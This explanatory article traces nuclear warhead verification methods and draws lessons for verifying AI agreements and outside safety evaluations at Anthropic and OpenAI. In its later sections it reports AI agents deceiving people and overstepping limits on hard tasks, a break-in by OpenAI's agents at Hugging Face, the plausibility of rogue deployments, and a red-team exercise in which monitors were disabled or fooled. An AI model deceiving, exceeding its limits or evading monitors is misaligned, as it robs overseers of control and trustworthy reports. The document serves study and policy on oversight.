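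The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such barriers from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted to place plutonium and uranium from weapons under permanent IAEA monitoring while it was still in its secret shape. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the initiative, recounts that the participants turned to barriers after looking for an instrument that couldn't pick up secrets and finding none. Their equipment would show inspectors only a pass or a fail after testing whether a container held plutonium, whether there was at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as in weapons, and whether the mass exceeded an agreed minimum.

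An object could pass all these tests without being a warhead. The participants considered checking that items were genuine warheads of particular models, but this raised much greater security concerns and would have required reference data known to be authentic, so they decided to accept secret objects without establishing what they were. Such a system could keep plutonium from returning to weapons but could not prove that a given weapon had been eliminated. By late 2001 a model agreement was nearly ready, but new governments in both countries chose, as Shea later put it, to "call it a success, and walk away". Scientists kept developing the equipment and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

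Britain and Norway built a simpler barrier and tested it in a staged inspection in June 2009, described in their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010). They swapped roles to avoid leaking real secrets. Norway played a nuclear-armed state dismantling a bomb, Britain played the inspectors, and radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. A detector was connected to an electronic unit that showed a green light if it found the declared material and a red light if not, then deleted the data.

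The hosts took away the inspectors' phones and watches, issued numbered notepads and read the notes afterwards. The inspectors marked seals with glitter scattered at random in glue, so that photographs would show if anyone had replaced one. Some seals peeled off the painted walls. At times the inspectors outnumbered the hosts, which gave some inspectors a chance to take measurements unsupervised.

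The barrier confirmed the material all four times, and both teams were highly confident that they had met their obligations. But no measure in the exercise could show that the object was a bomb of the declared type when the inspection began. An inspector could follow an object through every stage of dismantlement without knowing whether it had ever been a weapon, which Norway and the United Kingdom call the initialization problem.

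### The double trust problem

Both sides have to trust the electronics behind the light. The host must believe the device cannot leak its measurements, for example through a hidden transmitter. The inspector must believe it measures the object and doesn't just turn green on command. Glaser and colleagues call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication.

Protecting the host's secrets and checking the device for tampering make each other harder. The device will probably stay with the host before use, because a host is unlikely to allow an inspector's own electronics near a warhead, and the host could tamper with it there. If the inspector takes it away afterwards to look for tampering, it may carry secrets out of the building. The British and Norwegian engineers built their device from modules of ordinary components, so that the host could replace modules the inspector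 asked to examine. They thought that even after an inspection, inspectors could have every module except the one that processed the data, which is the one an inspector would most want to examine. The exercise only simulated checking the equipment that the hosts supplied.

Trust in the people involved is fragile too. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, an American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed how easily participants' confidence in the process could be disrupted.

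### A proof that reveals nothing else

A barrier collects the secret and is then meant to contain it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted inspectors to avoid collecting it at all, so they borrowed the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, a procedure that convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

An example with marbles illustrates the idea. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that both hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles into both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that she has done this. She then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts again. If the totals are equal, he can be confident that the bags were equal too, but he can't work out how many marbles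 they held because he never learned how many the last buckets started with.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) proposes inspecting warheads with neutrons. The host fires a beam through an object at a set of detectors. Dense parts of the object stop more neutrons, so the counts would form a picture of its insides, like an X-ray. To hide the picture, the host preloads the detectors with its complement, which has more counts where the warhead lets fewer neutrons through.

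Suppose a detector with nothing in front of it would count 1,200 neutrons. A detector behind a thick part of the real warhead would count only 300, so the host preloads it with 900. Another behind a thin part would count 800, so the host preloads it with 400. After the exposure, both detectors show about 1,200, as if there had been no object. The inspector knew this number beforehand and so learns nothing about the design.

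The random variation in the counts must not reveal anything either. Neutron counts vary by about the square root of their average, which is about 35 for an average of 1,200. The host makes the preload with neutrons, so it varies too, and the total has the same distribution as a single count averaging 1,200, whatever the warhead contributed. If every preload were exactly 900, only the warhead's 300 counts would vary, by about 17, and an inspector who saw many readings could work out the 300 from their spread.

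The host might cheat by presenting a hoax and preparing detectors to match it. If the hoax lets 500 neutrons through at the thick spot, the matching preload is 700. The inspector has one reference warhead known to be genuine and decides at random which preloaded detector set to use on which object.

| | Preloaded with 900, for the warhead | Preloaded with 700, for the hoax |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine warhead, adds 300 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
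| Hoax, adds 500 | 1,400 | 1,200 |

If the inspector pairs each set with its own object, both detectors show 1,200 and the hoax passes. Otherwise they show 1,000 and 1,400, both far outside the normal variation. The host prepares the sets before knowing the inspector's choice, so the hoax has a one in two chance of passing. Slides by Glaser (2015) give the inspector 50% confidence after one round and 95% after five. A host could also preload both sets with 800, which would give 1,100 and 1,300. These smaller errors might pass once, but repeated tests would reveal them.

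With more objects the host has more ways to cheat. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, consider *n* objects including the reference. If the host brings one hoax and one matching preload, the chance that the inspector pairs them is 1/*n*. The chance is the same if every object but the reference is a hoax, because then only the one genuine preload has to end up in the right place. It is much lower for numbers in between, for example 1 in 252 for five hoaxes among ten objects. A determined cheat would therefore fake everything. If the measurement itself misses a mismatch with probability *β*, the chance of escaping is at most

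1/*n* + *β*·(1 − 1/*n*)

For ten objects and *β* = 0.1, this is 19%. A second round, with fresh detectors and a new random choice, would bring it below 4%.

A host who cheats also loses some of the secrecy. The surplus of 200 in the table is how much more the hoax lets through than the warhead at that spot, so an inspector who could guess what the hoax was made of would learn something about the warhead. A badly prepared preload would leak information in the same way even if the host were honest, so the host depends on its technicians' accuracy.

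### A laboratory test with metal cubes

Philippe and colleagues tested the measurement at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory with two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium in place of a warhead. Seven glass tubes stood in a row behind the cubes. Each held tiny droplets in a gel, and a fast neutron can make a droplet boil into a visible bubble. The tubes store the preload without electronics, so there is much less for the host to tamper with or the inspector to bug. The protocol also lets inspectors take spare tubes home to test.

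The team preloaded the tubes for one arrangement of cubes, then put five arrangements in the beam ten times each, for a total of about 1,200 bubbles per tube. The matching arrangement gave readings that varied around the expected number, as chance would predict. Swapping the cubes from left to right, adding a steel cube or removing one gave readings that a genuine match would produce less than once in a quadrillion tests. Replacing a steel cube with an aluminium one was harder to detect, because a genuine match would give readings that far off about once in 77 tests. A rule strict enough to reject this hoax would therefore sometimes reject a genuine object too, unless the two sides repeated the test.

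This is good evidence that the cancelling works, but much weaker evidence that inspectors could catch a sophisticated hoax, because the experiment used no plutonium or uranium and only one angle and one neutron energy. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (MIT, 2016) proposed another method that hides the data without electronics and would check an object's isotopes as well as its shape.

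Comparing a warhead with a reference is reliable only if the reference is genuine. To obtain a genuine one, the inspectors could choose a deployed missile and have the host remove its warhead. The host would not know in advance which missile they would choose, and it would take a serious risk by putting dummies on weapons it relied on. This would solve much of the initialization problem that Britain and Norway left open, but it requires the state to have warheads in service.

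### From warheads to AI

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) reviews more than fifty years of nuclear inspections to judge whether states could verify compliance with an AI treaty. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest verification system for each type of nuclear treaty. Weaker versions did fail, most notably the IAEA's older system, which concentrated on declared sites and did not stop Iraq from nearly building a bomb. Baker expects that states could reduce the main difficulties with AI to a level they had managed with nuclear treaties. They would first need ways to inspect AI chips without exposing the data on them, and a limited early system that they could expand, as the IAEA expanded its checks from research reactors to all of a country's nuclear facilities.

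The nuclear record supports Baker's argument better for counting things than for inspecting them without revealing their design. Under the successful treaties Baker discusses, inspectors tracked uranium, plutonium, missiles or test explosions, which they could do without learning how a warhead worked. Examining an AI model is more like examining a warhead, and the warhead inspection projects described here got no further than exercises, prototypes and laboratory tests. Baker's argument is strongest for counting chips and checking where they are. For checking what the chips compute, it depends on inspection methods that researchers still had to develop.

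Some of the techniques also apply to AI. In the warhead protocol, the host has to finish the preloads before the inspector chooses. Similarly, an AI developer could give the inspector a cryptographic fingerprint of its whole training record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record, before the inspector picks which section to rerun. The double trust problem applies too, because a data centre's owner might tamper with a monitoring device and would worry that it was spying.

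Other parts of the nuclear approach depend on warheads being physical objects. Showing that two warheads match takes a neutron beam, whereas anyone with the fingerprints of two model files can compare them in moments. But a state that dismantles a warhead has one fewer, while a developer who deletes a model in front of an inspector may have kept a copy. The seals, cameras and radiation sweeps in the Norwegian exercise were meant to stop an object from leaving a building, but a copy of a model can leave over a cable. The Trilateral Initiative planned to detect the loss of about 1% of the monitored stock, on the view that a loss of that size could matter strategically, whereas a single copied file can contain an AI system's entire capability.

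A match also shows less for software than for warheads. Two sides can agree on how much warheads may differ, but any change to a file alters its fingerprint, so a fingerprint can't distinguish a harmless update from a forbidden one. And there is no reference copy of a dangerous model to compare against. Matching fingerprints show that a company is using the model that evaluators tested, but they don't show that the model is safe.

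Digital zero-knowledge proofs can establish more than whether two items match, and researchers have begun to apply them to AI models. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a prototype that uses them to track warheads, so that a state could show it was complying with a treaty without revealing sensitive operational data. The proof covers only the state's records, so someone must still check that those records correspond to real warheads. An AI developer could exploit the same gap by falsifying a model's training record.

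Verification has become a larger task since 2023. Baker considered only the training of models on large numbers of specialised chips, but with reasoning models the data centres that serve customers matter too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 paper by Baker and other researchers, covers both training and deployment. It adds separate monitoring devices and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes, to the earlier study's focus on mechanisms built into chips. Much of the equipment still had to be built and tested. No device attached to a declared chip can detect a hidden data centre or a copied file, but an employee might know about either, as a defector knew about Iraq's biological weapons.

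## METR at Anthropic: a published conclusion with redacted evidence

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like" access. It had promised stronger outside assessment a month earlier, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and it had signed a White House accord with a similar pledge. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff received company hardware and a workplace, and could use Anthropic's internal tools on nearly the same terms as its own risk assessment team.

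By then METR was nine weeks into its assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

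METR's question matters because AI systems that do much of the work of building their successors could improve faster than people can test them. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this, which is summarised in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects its models to improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI automating the research, rather than growth in compute or other inputs. It therefore matters to the company whether a speed-up is slightly below or slightly above twofold.

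### The right to redact and the right to say so

Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its safety decisions but can't publish everything behind them. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows the material to evaluators and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It hopes they will come to understand its systems almost as well as Anthropic does. It looks for evaluators who have technical expertise, own no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially. It has also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, but they get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

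Anthropic can redact any non-public information from METR's text, but it cannot veto METR's conclusions. METR can disclose the redactions and say whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR had set out this rule the day before Anthropic's announcement, in a statement of its approach to risk assessment. Anthropic described the redactions it could require as narrow, but in this case they removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

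METR's staff were in effect the information barrier, since they examined sensitive evidence and published a judgement. Unlike an electronic barrier, they could ask about anything they didn't understand, but they also remember the answers, so Anthropic has to trust them to keep its secrets. Everyone else has to trust their reasoning about the sensitive evidence.

METR disclosed several facts that bear on that trust. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. The public learned of this only because METR mentioned it. METR had not yet reached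 any conclusion on the compute split, so there was nothing to redact. A company can therefore keep information from readers without redacting it, by limiting what the evaluator studies.

### How METR estimated the speed-up

The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index, created by the research group Epoch AI, combines models' scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and that month, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

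The data included models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that their scores don't fit an account one could argue for from the public models alone, in which Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. No outsider could have measured the unreleased models, so METR gave readers new evidence here as well as a conclusion.

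The result still depends on the method. Other methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and the ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. The earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would cast doubt on the 1.9. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the comparison with their models misleading.

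Models also increasingly score close to the maximum on Anthropic's benchmarks, so further progress hardly shows. The benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how far the results carry over to broader abilities. METR settled on "around twice" the earlier rate but said that it would not be surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting both the uncertainty and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

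METR is less certain about what caused the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably played a part in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". According to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

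Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Like any other reader, Cotra could only ask what METR's conclusions would imply if they were true. A model's abilities depend on effective compute, which is the compute used in training multiplied by a factor for how efficiently the developer's methods use it. The growth rates of the two add up. Let *c* be the usual growth rate of compute and *m* that of the methods. If the total is to grow twice as fast while compute grows as before, the methods have to improve *r* times as fast as they used to, where

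*c* + *r·m* = 2(*c* + *m*), which gives *r* = 2 + *c*/*m*

If compute and methods contributed equally in the past, *r* is 3, and if methods contributed twice as much as compute, it is 2.5. Cotra estimates that *r* is about 2.5 to 3, but uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and compute for experiments. Under a simple economic formula that weights the two equally, progress rises with the square root of the researchers' work, so AI would have to multiply that work by *r*², or between 4 and 9, to speed up progress by a factor of *r*. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff have informally estimated that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

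The two numbers are close, but that only weakly supports METR's findings. Cotra's calculation assumes that progress has doubled because of AI, so it cannot confirm either point. Staff are also poor judges of their own speed. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic staff survey in May, it cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

### What Anthropic removed

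METR listed in a table the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It says that every redaction that mattered to its conclusions is either listed in that table or described at the relevant place in the report. Anthropic's stated reason applied to the redactions in general. The last column below gives what a rival might gain from each category, which is inferred from the category and not claimed by METR or Anthropic.

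| Evidence Anthropic withheld | What METR could still tell readers | What a rival might learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Key intermediate measures | That METR saw them | Which stages of training are improving fastest |
| Estimates of algorithmic progress | That faster growth in compute does not explain the speed-up | How much better methods can still achieve |
| Details of bottlenecks | That METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year | Which problems to spend money on and which to ignore |
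| Details of forecasts | That Anthropic had forecast a future model's results | How strong Anthropic expects its next models to be |

The redactions affect some of METR's findings much more than others. Readers can examine the evidence on pace, because they have the index, its confidence interval and the results of other methods. On the cause, they have METR's guess of 80% and its list of ways it could be wrong. They have to take METR's word for the finding that there is no obvious obstacle to further acceleration. A government deciding whether to act would probably care most about this finding.

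Mowshowitz reads the report as a hint that METR has a stronger case than it could publish, though he acknowledges that the public information alone could suggest a slower speed-up. But METR notes at the top of the report that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine the redacted evidence. Readers who assume the redactions hide conclusive proof may end up more confident than METR is.

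### What readers of the August report could have known

Anthropic had published its own account of the speed-up twelve weeks earlier, in a risk report that appeared on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The public version said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to Anthropic's production systems, as reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that it was less confident than before because its best task-based tests had saturated.

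A careful reader could therefore have concluded that research was speeding up and that Anthropic was losing its means of measuring by how much. But the report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", which would be true of both 1.2 and 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's phrase was not false, but the company left out the caveat that the true factor might plausibly exceed 2. Because its policy has a threshold at 2, that caveat was probably more useful to readers than the estimate itself.

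The need for secrecy does not seem to explain the omission. METR published the 1.97 in November, in a review that Anthropic also had the right to redact, so Anthropic evidently did not consider the figure dangerous then. In August, too, a rival could have learned very little about Anthropic's methods from a bare ratio. A general habit of hiding bad news does not explain the omission well either. In the same report, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not covered its contractors' conversations for eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the report moderately reassuring, presuming that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it", a presumption that readers of the public version could not test.

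### From reviewing Anthropic's reports to writing one

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year by then, and each review treated secrecy differently. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out. METR said its methods would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review. In March 2026, METR again received the unredacted text, this time of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers, and its published review addressed the redactions in the public version (METR, 2026).

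The review in May exposed a gap in this practice, because METR (2026) did not assess whether it was appropriate for Anthropic to leave unpublished evidence out of its February report. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions, but the report relied heavily on unpublished internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from elsewhere and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as negative.

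A rule about describing redactions does not help if a company never puts the evidence in its report. The November assessment solved part of this problem because METR wrote the text and decided which evidence to include. If Anthropic wanted something removed, METR could disclose the request. But the new arrangement also produced far more redaction. In METR's pilot assessment of four companies that spring, nothing the companies redacted was important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

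### Publishing the evidence or showing it to a few

Cotra had argued against this kind of outcome six weeks before METR published the assessment. Cotra defines evidence transparency as publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind a conclusion. Cotra thinks that reducing the risk of losing control of AI will eventually require technical standards for the whole industry, in every country. Neither companies nor outside scientists yet know enough about what each developer does, or how well it works, to discuss such standards.

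According to Cotra, published evidence would give companies common knowledge of each other's practices. Some have tried to share evidence privately but found it very difficult. Publication would also bring in outside scientists. They would be harmed by a catastrophe like everyone else but would gain much less than company staff from moving fast, so they would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed. Finally, publication would let people judge the evaluators. If an evaluator published only a verdict, nobody could tell whether the investigation was any good, and companies could get away with choosing friendly evaluators.

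The argument about companies works well for safety methods but badly for the evidence in METR's table. If a company publishes how it monitors its models, its rivals can make their own models safer, but if it publishes what speeds up its research, they can speed up too, which is the harm Anthropic says it wants to prevent. Cotra's example of success is METR's August investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR kept its prompts and code private, but Cotra says careful readers of the report can interpret the events about as well as Cotra can. Evidence of what agents did during an attack does little to help a developer train a better model, so METR could publish much more of it.

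Anthropic could show the evidence to more outside scientists under confidentiality agreements instead of publishing it. But those scientists could not argue about it in public, and Anthropic would have chosen who took part.

The concern about friendly evaluators applies fully to the November assessment, because a lenient evaluator could have published a similar conclusion with a similar table of withheld evidence, and readers could not have told the difference from the document alone. The best evidence that METR is not lenient comes from other documents. In May it agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report but called the report's evidence inadequate, and in November it said that Anthropic had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold in July. Readers can check some of that criticism against the public text, which gives them a reason to trust METR on what they cannot check.

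Anthropic can fairly answer that there might have been no report without a right to redact. A company that lets outsiders see its most valuable research data will want some control over what they publish. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the report depended on them. The dropped compute check suggests that Anthropic was willing to limit the work, so it might have given METR less access if METR had been free to publish more.

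### Requests for the full report

Some people have looked for a compromise between publishing the evidence and showing it only to METR. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows, including the full report. In Britain, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November. According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), Byrne asked for the complete version or an explanation of each redaction within a week.

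White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but said the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White gave these reasons for the redactions as a whole and did not address them individually. White accepted that withholding the information "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

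Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December and arguing that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee. This request tests Anthropic's motives better than the first, because publication would give the evidence to every rival, whereas a confidential copy would reach them only through a leak. If Anthropic refuses again, both of its reasons will depend on the committee being unable to keep a secret. That objection is possible, since each new reader adds some risk, but White did not raise it in the letter.

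### What a described redaction preserves

Byrne could ask for the missing evidence because METR had described the redactions and said the evidence mattered. Readers of the August report had no such notice about the caveat on exceeding 2, so nobody outside could have asked for it. A published description also lets people track how much a company withholds from one report to the next, and makes it embarrassing to withhold too much.

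The public part was also enough for Cotra to judge that Anthropic had already crossed its policy threshold. Cotra needed only a rough figure for the pace and METR's opinion that AI was the main cause. At the time, the company's filing for a share sale still said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

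A description of the redacted evidence is much less useful for judging whether METR was right. A scientist who knows that METR examined bottlenecks still cannot tell whether it overlooked one, and cannot recalculate the 80% from a list of categories. Much of the hidden evidence has several plausible readings, so another competent team could have reached a different conclusion from it. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's conclusion and publish its own without revealing more to rivals than METR's report did. By early December, none of the other evaluators Anthropic had named had access as deep as METR's.

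## One evaluator, several rival companies

METR also holds secrets that belong to Anthropic's competitors. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it carried out a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it published in May as its first Frontier Risk Report. Each company showed METR material that it would not normally show the other three. This allowed METR to study practices across the industry, but it also meant that a single leak at METR could expose several companies' secrets.

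### What the four companies shared

METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw reasoning the model writes as it works. They also shared non-public information on what these models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going.

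METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public details could appear in the public report. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. Later, in June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model under a standard confidentiality agreement, and this time OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

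The pilot found that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

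METR credits the breadth and depth of its access for a conclusion with fewer caveats than its earlier ones. For example, it could report that none of the four companies' best models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, which makes the models easier to monitor. No company could have established that about its rivals. But each company also learned that the other three had not switched to a design that hides the reasoning. This was probably of little use to a competitor, but each company can learn something about the others from any finding that covers all four.

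### The right to leave quietly

Any of the companies could have withdrawn without public notice until it approved the use of its information. METR offered this option partly because its work depends on good relations with companies. Readers therefore cannot tell whether any companies besides the four that finished had started and then withdrawn.

As an invented example, suppose that a quarter of companies would get alarming results, and that half of those withdraw, along with 5% of the rest. Only about 15% of the remaining companies would then have alarming results, so the published report would make the industry look safer than it is. If METR announced withdrawals, readers could infer that a company that left had a 77% chance of having alarming results. But a company that expected readers to draw that inference might never join, and METR would then learn nothing about it.

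The option also works less well the second time. METR designed the pilot to be repeatable and tentatively planned another round for late 2026. If one of the original four is missing from the next report, people will ask why.

### The comparisons METR avoided

METR set a high bar for both contesting and disclosing redactions. The companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It did not disclose the removal of other details that supported its main claims.

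METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. In its progress report, it calls their monitoring systems "of variable quality" but does not say whose were weak. Governments and customers would probably find company-specific findings more useful than a verdict on the industry as a whole.

Ranking the companies on the METR progress report's criticisms of monitoring could have been unfair, because it would have penalised the company that let METR look most closely. The most detailed criticism concerns Anthropic, which had let a METR researcher work inside the company for weeks. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so current models would find it very hard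 to do the same. The progress report describes no similar exercise at Google, Meta or OpenAI.

Anonymity does not protect companies well in such a small group either. If METR attributes an incident to one unnamed company, the public has four candidates, but the three uninvolved companies can rule themselves out and may know enough about their rivals to guess.

A commenter on METR's summary of the report wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That was probably true in the spring, but in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and by September both Anthropic and OpenAI were promising outside evaluators much deeper access.

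### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Two months later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models.

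| Assessor | Subject | Scope and publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is agreed in principle |
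| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings published |

The assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information. Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), do not let OpenAI remove something simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Readers could then see when OpenAI had narrowed an investigation, as Anthropic did when it dropped the planned check of its compute.

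Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and outsiders have no other way to study those models. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. So people outside the company's management will see the evidence, but the public will have to rely on them to act on it.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported in September that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors made them public. Delay works well for a security flaw, because the details are most useful to attackers before the flaw is fixed. It does little to protect a training method, which may still be valuable to a rival months later. With a delay, the public also hears about some dangers only after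 they have passed.

Conversations with staff are harder to control than documents. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that employees help assessors find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

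Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but concludes they fall short of Altman's promise. He adds that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

### Three dismissals

The limits on talking to staff drew particular attention because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays the allegation that they shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said its investigation found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", but did not say what the information was or who received it.

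The three then posted a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, accusing the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. OpenAI responded on 9 October that the dismissals followed a breach of trust and "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the company's technical contact for the two outside evaluators on the case. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for the way he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further details.

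Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI. The letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

These accounts conflict about OpenAI's motive, but parts of both could be true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can tell it more than the company allows, and a company can enforce its rules more strictly against staff who cause it trouble. An outsider would need to see the rules, the messages and what OpenAI had cleared METR to receive to judge the case. Some of that is probably confidential, so only someone with access to the company's secrets could review the case properly.

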